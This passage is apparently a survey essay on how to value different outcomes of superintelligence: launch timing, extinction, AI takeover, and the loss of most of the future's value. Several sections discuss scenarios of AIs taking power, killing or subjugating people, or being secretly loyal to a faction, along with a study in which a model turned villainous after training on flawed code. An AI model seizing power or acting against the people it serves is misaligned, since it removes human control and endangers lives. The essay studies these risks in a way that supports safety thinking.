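Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

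(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 1,400 would become 60 and the threshold would fall to 33%.

People could also launch later, when the risk is lower. Suppose one person in 40 dies each year while the world waits, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's basic formula then implies waiting until the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, which roughly balances the chance of dying during the wait. The best delay is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50% and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If it starts at 10%, there is no reason to wait. The best delay is also shorter when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting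 achieves little.

People may value additional years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom allows for this with an estimate from health economics, but it makes little difference when the possible gain is so large. It would lower the threshold from 97% to about 93% in the simple choice between launching now and never launching.

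In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could backfire by moving AI development into the military or to less cooperative countries.

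The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and the old and ill have less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want an earlier launch. Jones similarly finds that poorer people should be more willing to risk their lives for a chance to become richer. People's opinions also depend on how large they think the risk is. Olle Haggstrom, a mathematician who was 58 when he responded to Bostrom's paper, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65 and finds the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances.

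Bostrom's 97% is a threshold for extinction, or more generally for the expected share of people who die. The acceptable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher, plausibly even 100%, because some people might survive it. If takeover were certain and killed about half of all people on average, as Greenblatt estimates, average life expectancy would still be 700 years, provided that the AIs gave survivors the full benefit of their medicine. That is a big assumption, because an AI that cares just enough to leave people alive may not cure their ageing.

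Average life expectancy is also a poor guide to what is right. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would approve of it. Someone with a person-affecting view can reject it too, by giving extra weight to those who lose the most.

### The value of humankind as such

Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see a difference. Those who think the chance of extinction is worse probably value humankind in a way that counting deaths leaves out.

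Species preservationism is the simplest human-centred view. Barnett, who rejects it, says its supporters would accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, and the billions of early deaths that would follow, to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. That is true of someone who ranks the survival of the species above almost everything else, but a more moderate preservationist could also care about the people who would die early and reject the delay.

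Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only as a source of happy lives. People often respond to this kind of value by preserving a thing rather than trying to make more of it. Someone who values blue whales, for example, wants the species to survive but need not want as many whales as possible. Frick can therefore say that extinction would be terrible without accepting a duty to fill the galaxies with people.

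In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody dies early in the second case, yet Scheffler expects that many activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for instance, could no longer hope to help future patients. If he is right, the prospect of extinction harms people alive now even if extinction comes after their deaths, so it matters on person-affecting views too. AI successors might reduce this harm if they took an interest in what we left behind, since a historian could then write for artificial readers.

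G. A. Cohen's essay *Rescuing Conservatism* defends the idea that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. This counts against Shiller's proposal to replace ourselves with superior beings, though not decisively, because Cohen allowed that other considerations can outweigh the reason to conserve. His principle also covers much more than the human species, so it would count to some extent against a near-best future that eliminated every existing language, landscape and institution.

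On all three accounts, the empty world is the worst of the five futures, and AI replacement is as bad or nearly as bad. The preserved humans future avoids extinction, but if humanity's value lies partly in the art, science and moral thought that people produce together, a comfortable population that had given these up would have lost much of that value.

### How people judge extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether the public thinks extinction is uniquely bad, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between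 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second difference was taken to mean that they found extinction uniquely bad, since that step adds fewer deaths than the first but leaves nobody to rebuild.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. The table shows what share of the people who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The full samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

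| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors go on to a very long utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

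The public's answers to the basic question fit a person-affecting view, since the first catastrophe kills 80% of people and extinction kills only the remaining 20%. In the sterility version, which resembles Scheffler's infertility case, people are sterilised instead of killed. This change doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The share rose less in the United States, and that rise could be due to chance.

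The utopia version changed the most minds. Many people therefore seem to value human survival partly for the good lives it would make possible, whereas a strict species preservationist would want humankind to survive even without a utopia. But participants given this version were also told that extinction would end all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been responding to that loss.

Newer research finds that people have several reasons for wanting to avoid extinction. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two groups in the United States and one in China. In each group, 66% to 70% thought extinction within 100 years would be bad, and most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect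 future generations, and the pain of those who would die, of which only the last is mainly about harm to people now alive.

People thought extinction was bad, but preventing it was not their top concern. Americans who ranked eight public priorities put reducing extinction risk sixth on average, behind law and order but ahead of transport. Coleman and colleagues also asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. That group was no more willing than other respondents to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other current problems.

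No one in either set of studies was asked to compare an empty world with one in which AIs carry on. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants also imagined extinction as a catastrophe with great suffering, so their answers may partly be about the suffering.

### Partiality and the charge of speciesism

People can favour humankind without claiming that it is better than anything that might replace it, just as parents put their own children first without believing that other children matter less to the world. A person who is partial to humans would reject AI replacement even if the AIs built a splendid civilisation. They would also object to an outcome in which humans are preserved but AIs take nearly everything. Partiality matters most in AI replacement, where the interests of humans and the total value of the future can diverge most.

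Bernard Williams defended this attitude in his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who take charge of the Earth, study us carefully, and conclude that the world would be better if they removed us. Anyone who accepts their calculation and cares only about the best overall result should help them. Williams thought the question left for us would be which side we were on. When the economist Tyler Cowen told Peter Singer, a leading utilitarian, that he doubted any utilitarian would fight for the aliens, Singer said he would.

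AI Frontiers uses the "utility monster" to make a similar objection. This is an imaginary being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that a utilitarian should give it everything. If AIs became utility monsters, utilitarianism would imply that we should let them replace us, a conclusion most people find appalling.

These reactions may not all come from partiality. Suppose Williams's aliens planned to remove another intelligent species that we had never met. Many people would still object, and partiality towards humans could not explain why. They might think the aliens had no right to do it, or doubt that anyone could be trusted with such a calculation.

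Barnett calls species preservationism speciesist because it discriminates by species and rules out, even in principle, an AI civilisation as valuable as ours. The charge is serious, since few people would excuse someone who wanted the future to belong to one race and called this loyalty. Williams argued that racism is different because racists seldom treat race alone as a sufficient reason and usually rely on false claims about intelligence or character. People openly treat the fact that someone is human as a reason to help them, without having to claim that humans have special importance to the universe. This shows that the two attitudes differ, but a preference can be unfair even if people state it openly.

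Another, simpler reply is that deciding not to create AI successors discriminates against nobody, because it takes nothing away from any existing being. This no longer holds once conscious AIs exist and have interests of their own. Partiality then has limits too, just as parents may rescue their own child first but may not kill someone else's child to get their own into a better school. Similarly, partiality might justify keeping humans in control of their future, but it would not justify treating conscious AIs cruelly.

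*Humans first*, a set of experiments on why people value animals less than humans, found two different attitudes. Many participants judged that every individual should put its own species first, which is close to Williams's position. Some participants also thought that humans were superior in an absolute sense, which is harder to defend against the charge of speciesism.

People may also be biased against AIs. *Substratism*, which reports five experiments, notes that people have little moral concern for AIs, even ones described as indistinguishable from humans. A lack of human abilities cannot explain the low concern for those AIs. People may be prejudiced against silicon, or they may doubt that a machine feels anything, however human it seems. The doubt is more reasonable, because replacing humans with AIs that turned out to feel nothing could be an irreversible mistake.

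### Rights and consent

An act can be wrong even if its results are good. A surgeon would be wrong to kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and an AI would wrong people by killing them even if it used their resources well. This reason is strongest against the empty world and AI replacement, where almost everyone is killed. It is also the clearest objection to preserved humans, because it applies even if the people in that scenario are healthy, numerous and content.

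The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. Several billion people under AI rule would be in a similar position. They would live comfortably only as long as the AIs allowed it, and they could not remove the AIs or appeal to anyone else.

Individuals may have little say today, but together they can vote out a government. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse to obey. AIs that did all the work and held all the weapons would not depend on people in this way.

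People in the preserved humans future might come to like their rulers, and a poll might find near-unanimous support. That support would be weak evidence of consent if the AIs had shaped everyone's opinions, or if voting against them could not change anything. Children born after the takeover would never have lost power, but they would still live at the AIs' mercy. A voluntary handover would be different if people understood what they were agreeing to and were free to refuse. It could still be a terrible mistake, but people could not object that the AIs had taken power without their consent.

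AIs might not be able to violate rights. If they couldn't understand or respond to moral reasons, a takeover would be more like an earthquake, which kills people without wronging them. The complaint would then be against the developers for exposing everyone to the risk. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is open to the same objection, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent however good the odds are, and nobody has asked the world's population for its consent.

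Surveys suggest that many people would refuse an AI takeover. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 63% of US adults in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 US adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned.

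Requiring everyone's agreement would rule out every policy, including delay. A patient with a fatal disease that advanced AI might cure has not agreed to wait, just as other people have not agreed to the risk of a takeover. Developers and governments could still seek approval through a fair political process, though a law passed in one country would not mean that people elsewhere who face the same risk had consented.

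## Futures in which humans survive but most value is lost

People could avoid extinction, keep AIs under control, respect everyone's rights, and still end up with only a small part of the value they could have achieved. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by William MacAskill and colleagues, argues that this kind of loss is a much larger problem than extinction and AI takeover combined.

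### Surviving and flourishing

The series splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

*S*, for surviving, is the probability that nothing that happens this century guarantees a future with close to zero value. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is the one humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they could go, so it isn't the best imaginable future.

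The fractions are defined by gambles. For example, a future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

MacAskill and his co-author Philip Trammell illustrate the model with an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%. The table shows the effect of halving each gap.

| Situation | *S* | *F* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
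| Half the gap in *S* closed | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Half the gap in *F* closed | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Half of both gaps closed | 90% | 55% | 49.5% |

Progress on flourishing (*F*) adds 36 percentage points, while progress on survival (*S*) adds one. This 36-to-1 ratio holds whenever people close the same share of both gaps. If they instead raise each factor by one percentage point, the gain from *F* is eight times the gain from *S*.

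In general, closing a given share of the gap in *F* is worth

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*)

times as much as closing the same share of the gap in *S*. This is above 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*, so the exact figures matter less than their order. MacAskill and Trammell consider a range from 65% and 50%, where the ratio is 1.9, to 99% and 1%, where it is 9,801. They settle on about 100. These ratios compare how much there is to gain and leave out how hard it would be to gain it.

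### What counts as surviving

The term "Surviving" is misleading because it depends on how much value a future has, not on whether anyone is alive. A future counts as surviving unless its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where extinction is 0% and the best feasible future is 100%. Extinction followed by nothing valuable therefore doesn't count, and neither does a takeover by AIs that do nothing worthwhile, even if they leave several billion people healthy on Earth. But a takeover by AIs that create a moderate amount of value counts as surviving, even if every human dies. Partial value loss normally counts too, as do futures full of suffering, which lower *F*.

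MacAskill and Trammell admit that this division can be unintuitive. They chose it to fit how people use the idea of existential catastrophe, so that someone following Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome would work only on *S*. Subtracting Christiano's 46% chance of an irreversibly damaged future from 100% doesn't give *S*, because some of those futures would still have considerable value.

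The placement of a single future above or below the 0.1% line can greatly change the comparison between *S* and *F*. With the values used earlier for the five example futures (100%, 10%, 1%, 0% and 0%), the preserved humans future is above the line at 1%. The hypothetical forecaster then has an *S* of 90% and an *F* of about 37%, and raising *F* to 100% would add about 15 times as much expected value as raising *S* to 100%. If the preserved humans future were worth 0.05% instead, it would fall below the line, *S* would drop to 78%, and *F* would rise to 42%. The ratio would then fall to about 5, although the overall expected value would still be about 33%.

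*S* and *F* may also be linked. In an example with invented numbers, MacAskill and Trammell describe a world that is equally likely to be well run, with an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% for *F* and 20% for the risk. But most catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so anyone who prevents one has a 95% chance of being in that world, and the future they save has an average *F* of only 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell also mention a possible link in the other direction. If computers can in principle do far more with each operation than anyone now knows, an AI takeover is more likely, but the best futures would also contain more value.

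### Why a near-best future might be a small target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures would be "mostly great", meaning worth at least half as much as the best feasible future. They start with past moral catastrophes that people at the time did not recognise. For most of recorded history, societies practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people cruelly, and often even the victims did not see this as wrong.

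Most moral views imply that a catastrophe is happening now, though they disagree about what it is. An opponent of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare. If one widely accepted flaw can do so much damage today, another could do the same in a future that its inhabitants like.

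MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives, free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. Nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. On some views this future would still waste most of its potential, and one possible reason is that it is far too small. If only pleasure matters, the resources its people spend on art and friendship could perhaps have produced much more bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, a civilisation that chose pure bliss would have made the opposite mistake. People could also ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs.

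A single flaw can remove most of a future's value if value is the product of several factors instead of their sum. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The average score is 0.78, but the product is 0.02.

In a simple version of the model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future then scores 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.99th percentile, which stands for the best feasible future, scores about 0.64, so the average future has about 5% of the best feasible value. Only about one future in 160 has at least half of it.

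Much of this pessimism comes from treating the factors as independent. A society that is wise about animals may also be wise about digital minds and the use of space. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would be mostly great, roughly 20 times as many as if the factors were independent. The real world is probably somewhere between these two cases.

### Bounded and unbounded value

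MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for a theory of value on which a wide range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On unbounded views such as total utilitarianism, value can grow without limit, in proportion to the resources that people use well. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way but expanded no further would therefore lose nearly all the achievable value, as in the earlier single-galaxy example.

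Humans could use most of the galaxies and still lose most of the possible value if the best uses are many times better than the merely good ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, but it suggests that the best experiences can be far better than the rest.

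On bounded views, extra goods add less and less value as the total approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so the value humanity adds is again roughly proportional to resources.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, so that a common-sense utopia around a single star already achieves half the maximum value. How many futures come close to the best then depends on how we count bad things. One method is to apply the same curve to goods and bads separately and add the results. If a civilisation uses all 10²² reachable stars but devotes one part in 10²² to bad things, it creates one star system's worth of bads. These reach at least half the negative limit, so the future can be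 at most half as good as the best, however many goods it contains.

Another method is to subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve to what remains, which makes the target large because plenty of goods can compensate for some bads. But suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough happiness to balance them. Adding one pleasant solar system would turn it from a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible and conclude that a large target is unlikely. However, unbounded views also have consequences that are hard to accept, so this is a weaker reason to reject the more forgiving view than it first appears.

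### Agreement and trade

People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the Forethought series, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people would aim at the best futures.

People might come to agree on what is best and want to bring it about. They already agree widely that health, wealth and freedom are good, and attitudes to slavery, democracy and women's rights have improved. But health and wealth help with almost any goal, so agreement about them is weak evidence of agreement about final goals. Slight differences in goals that matter little now can lead to very different outcomes when people pursue those goals much further. Past moral progress also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens, people who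 don't yet exist and digital minds designed never to complain can't do.

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people may ignore moral advice they dislike. Politicians, for instance, tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth might make people more generous, because they could give money away and still have everything they want for themselves. But today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth might earn annually.

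Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they might seem so strange that people who learned them would refuse to act on them. If they don't, people who start from different values have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which minds and experiences contain the most happiness, and each could then consider the other's ideal future a waste.

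Trade looks more promising because people don't have to agree. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, giving both groups nearly everything they want. In a similar example from Greenblatt, status-seekers leave most computing power to altruists. Groups can also use the same resources to satisfy different values. If one group cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create minds that have both.

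Trade works less well when both groups want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two religions that value worship above all else but worship different gods have little to offer each other. If only a few people hold power, there may also be nobody to bargain on behalf of the best moral view.

Threats could undo the gains from trade. A group that didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless another group gave up resources. If groups used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, a person who weighs good and bad equally would think the future had lost about two percentage points of its value, but someone who weighs bad things 100 times as heavily would consider the future worse than nothing.

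Overall, these arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%. His estimate is probably still very uncertain, since new arguments changed it so much.

### How people could lose most of the value

A bad arrangement would matter less if later generations could change it. MacAskill argues elsewhere in the Forethought series that new technology could soon make such arrangements permanent in at least four ways.

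A government could lock in its values. It might train an AI to understand and enforce its constitution, put that AI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. The government could restart an original copy from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Leaders might also stop themselves from ageing, or design the next generation to agree with them. They wouldn't need all these powers at the start, because a regime that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

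Locking in values this way requires AIs that reliably do what their makers want. Progress on alignment could therefore lower the risk of an AI takeover while making it easier for a human regime to stay in power for ever.

Second, a small group could take power. Its members might use AIs that are secretly loyal to them, or they might have sole access to the best systems for military planning and cyberattacks. Even if they ruled kindly, other people would have little bargaining power to secure a share of space for their own ideals.

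Third, people could mistreat digital minds. Even if these minds don't suffer like the digital workers described earlier, their owners could give them much worse lives than they could have had. But giving them full voting rights might also be a mistake, because they could multiply so fast that they soon outvoted everyone else. That would be a disaster if human values are especially important.

Fourth, people could waste the resources of space. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would reward whoever was most willing and able to grab them, while dividing them equally might give galaxies to people with no use for them. Leaving most of space empty would also lose nearly all value on a totalist view, though some environmentalists and people who prioritize preventing suffering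 might prefer it.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance (the spread of possible outcomes) in the future's value. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is his personal judgement and depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

If a few people used obedient AIs to seize the world, everybody else could be as powerless as after an AI takeover. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people carry out coups, leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he points out that developers reward AIs for being honest, patient and kind, whereas evolution and everyday life have often rewarded selfishness in people.

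An average AI may therefore be nicer than an average person, but the relevant comparison is between an AI that would seize power and a person who would. As with Barnett's argument, an AI's takeover is some evidence that its other values are bad too. Davidson thinks this evidence is only moderate, because whether an AI seizes power may depend more on its respect for rules than on its long-term goals. Training could make an AI care about good things without making it obedient.

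A person who seizes control of the world is also likely to be worse than the average person. Such people tend to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and some may be sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He adds that an AI able to take over would probably be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, though a dictator could ask AIs for advice.

Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. Future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and could end up with goals that lead them to use the universe poorly. A dictator with unlimited wealth and no rivals would also have less reason to mistreat people.

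In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that reward-based training often gives AIs goals that developers did not intend and that may not make sense to humans. The earlier experiment in which GPT-4o behaved like a villain after training on flawed code also suggests that an AI's good character can be fragile. But a villain's values are recognisably human, so the experiment is weaker evidence that AIs will have alien goals.

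The same reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction than a takeover by a human dictator, because few people want humanity to die out and much of what dictators want, including fear and admiration, comes from other people. The reader added that things could improve as long as people are alive. Someone else replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so history can't show what they would have done without that need. In this person's view, a dictator who could replace people with more agreeable AIs might kill over 95% of humanity.

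Experiments with games are weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do. A reader of Davidson's original post quoted a study in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, cooperated about 65% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. People cooperated about 37% of the time. However, the model had nothing to win or lose in the game.

The risk of extinction is a good reason to fear AI takeover more than a human coup if we care mainly about people alive now or humanity's survival. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that an AI takeover would kill everyone, which is probably much higher than the chance that a human coup would. A total utilitarian would care more about what the new rulers did with the rest of space. Greenblatt prefers a human dictator on that basis too, so he and Davidson disagree about which rulers would create more value. Davidson's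 case is more convincing for AIs whose training nearly worked, since they are more likely to have kept some human values.

### Objections to scoring futures against the best

MacAskill's earlier example of a happy society that never leaves the solar system is also a problem for these scores. On an unbounded view, a common-sense utopia of that size is worth less than a 0.001% chance of a near-best future with extinction otherwise. Many people would conclude that the score undervalues the utopia, because a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are much more than a slight improvement on extinction.

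MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the ranking seems wrong and treat this as a reason to consider bounded views. They point out that the score is relative, so a future with a low score can still be wonderful for everyone in it. Even if the gamble were better in theory, it could be wrong to take it with other people's lives.

These replies make the low scores easier to accept, but they weaken the case for treating the missing value as an enormous loss. The model implies that the difference between a 10% future and the best feasible one is nine times the difference between a 10% future and extinction. Someone who rejects the gambles behind the scores has little reason to believe that. Some moral views don't fit the scale, because it only works if people can rank any two futures.

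The scores also depend on what counts as 100%. In the example with five independent factors, the same average future is worth about 5% of a future at the 99.99th percentile but about 11% of one at the 99th. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this discovery would have cut the score of any future confined to the Milky Way about a billionfold, without making that future any worse to live in.

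*F* also depends on which outcome is assigned zero value. If aliens would use half of our share of space after we died out, counting only the difference that humanity makes would lower *F* from 10% to about 7.7%, on assumptions that MacAskill and Trammell use for illustration.

The choice of scale can reverse a decision for someone who is unsure which theory of value is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and a risky one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The safe option is much better if the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is treated as equal across all the theories. If the comparison instead starts from smaller judgements that pairs of theories share, the risky option is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first method because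 it would give an unbounded view less weight whenever the universe turned out to be larger.

These objections make any precise figure for *F* doubtful, but survival becomes the larger problem only if *F* is higher than *S*. In these examples, changing the percentile or allowing for aliens still leaves *F* well below *S*. A theory on which the common-sense utopia is already close to the best feasible future could raise *F* above *S*.

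Another objection is that, even on this scale, solving alignment would bring most of the remaining value. Soares gives humans with aligned superintelligence a nearly 100% chance of reaching some kind of utopia, which supports this objection. If *F* were 90% and *S* still 80%, the expected value would be 72%. Making survival certain would then add 18 percentage points, compared with eight for perfect flourishing.

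Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI pursues what people would want after ideal reflection, the objection is close to true by definition. If it does what its owners ask, they could use it mainly for their own consumption, as Barnett expects. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that many early readers thought even a dictator would eventually work out what was best and do it. They reply that a dictator might never ask what was best, or might accept only advice that fitted existing beliefs. Forethought counts choosing good values for AIs as work on flourishing, so *F* already includes part of what the objection calls solving alignment.

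## Whether priorities should follow the distinctions

People who want to reduce the risks from AI can treat extinction, takeover and partial loss of value as one problem or as several. If every useful project reduced all three risks in the same proportion, the choice would make no practical difference.

### The case for a single class

Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule needs to know which action makes an OK outcome most likely, but not how a catastrophe would happen or how good the different OK outcomes are.

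Maxipok works if futures are either nearly worthless or nearly best. Suppose every possible future is worth either 0 or 100. Expected value is then 100 times the probability of a good future, so an action that maximises that probability also maximises expected value. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They reject it and argue that people who follow maxipok will sometimes make the future worse.

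In their example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone with a bioweapon. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% for as long as it lasts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. With 0 for the world as it is and 1 for the world with the new government, the change in expected value is

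(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The left-hand term is the gain in safety, and the right-hand term is the change in how good a surviving future would be. If *K*₀ is 100, the gain in safety adds 1 point (0.01 × 100) and the loss of quality subtracts 5 (1 × −5). Following maxipok would mean choosing the government even though it makes the future worse by 4 points. With these numbers, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

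Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations would gradually approach the best course once they were good enough, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people who knew that moral arguments would change their minds might avoid hearing them, or commit their resources in advance so that changing their minds would make no difference.

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources were over a thousand times as valuable as nearly any other likely use. A civilisation would then achieve almost all possible value or almost none, depending on whether it found that use. MacAskill and Assadi test this idea with a choice between ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of your life, and three days of the best experience possible followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times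 as long as three days, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times better than the best of their life should take the three days. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten years are better, or at least not clearly worse, but admit that people may be bad at imagining experiences no human has had.

The paper's strongest objection is that different groups may divide up space. If groups that use resources in the best way hold 30% of the galaxies and everyone else wastes theirs, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible future, which is neither nearly worthless nor nearly best. Anyone who raised those groups' share to 31% would add about one percentage point of value without preventing a catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the short version of the paper, replied that if a vast number of groups shared space, their average might be very hard to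 shift. Avoiding extinction before the division would then matter most.

Another commenter pointed out that a rule of thumb only has to be right more often than the alternatives. The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most arrangements that permanently cut humanity off from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of their value. Those arrangements would be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean preventing them too. In that case, supporters and critics of maxipok would recommend much of the same work.

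Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, also argues for putting extinction first because it is permanent, while the effects of most actions fade within centuries at most. A reader replied that preventing extinction now has a lasting effect only if the risk later becomes very low, since otherwise people die out later. If settling space lowers the risk, it might also make values and institutions permanent. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who cared only about civilisation's survival would have no reason to prioritise AI alignment, because AIs that killed everyone could carry civilisation on.

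A narrower claim is that priorities should hardly depend on how likely takeover is to lead to extinction. Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's notes that changing this probability from 10% to 90% "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" on typical worldviews. Christiano has said much the same about his own priorities, although he thinks the difference is important in itself. Preventing a takeover also prevents any extinction that would have followed, so people working to prevent one don't need to know whether humans would have survived it.

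### Pressman's two buttons

Pressman's choice between two buttons supports the opposite approach. One button carries a 15% chance of permanent collapse. It represents a 30-year pause in AI development, during which a nuclear war might kill 95% of people and leave the survivors without the easily accessible fossil fuels they would need to rebuild industry. The other button carries a 10% chance of replacement by AIs whose future is worth 70% of ours. It represents pressing ahead with AI development.

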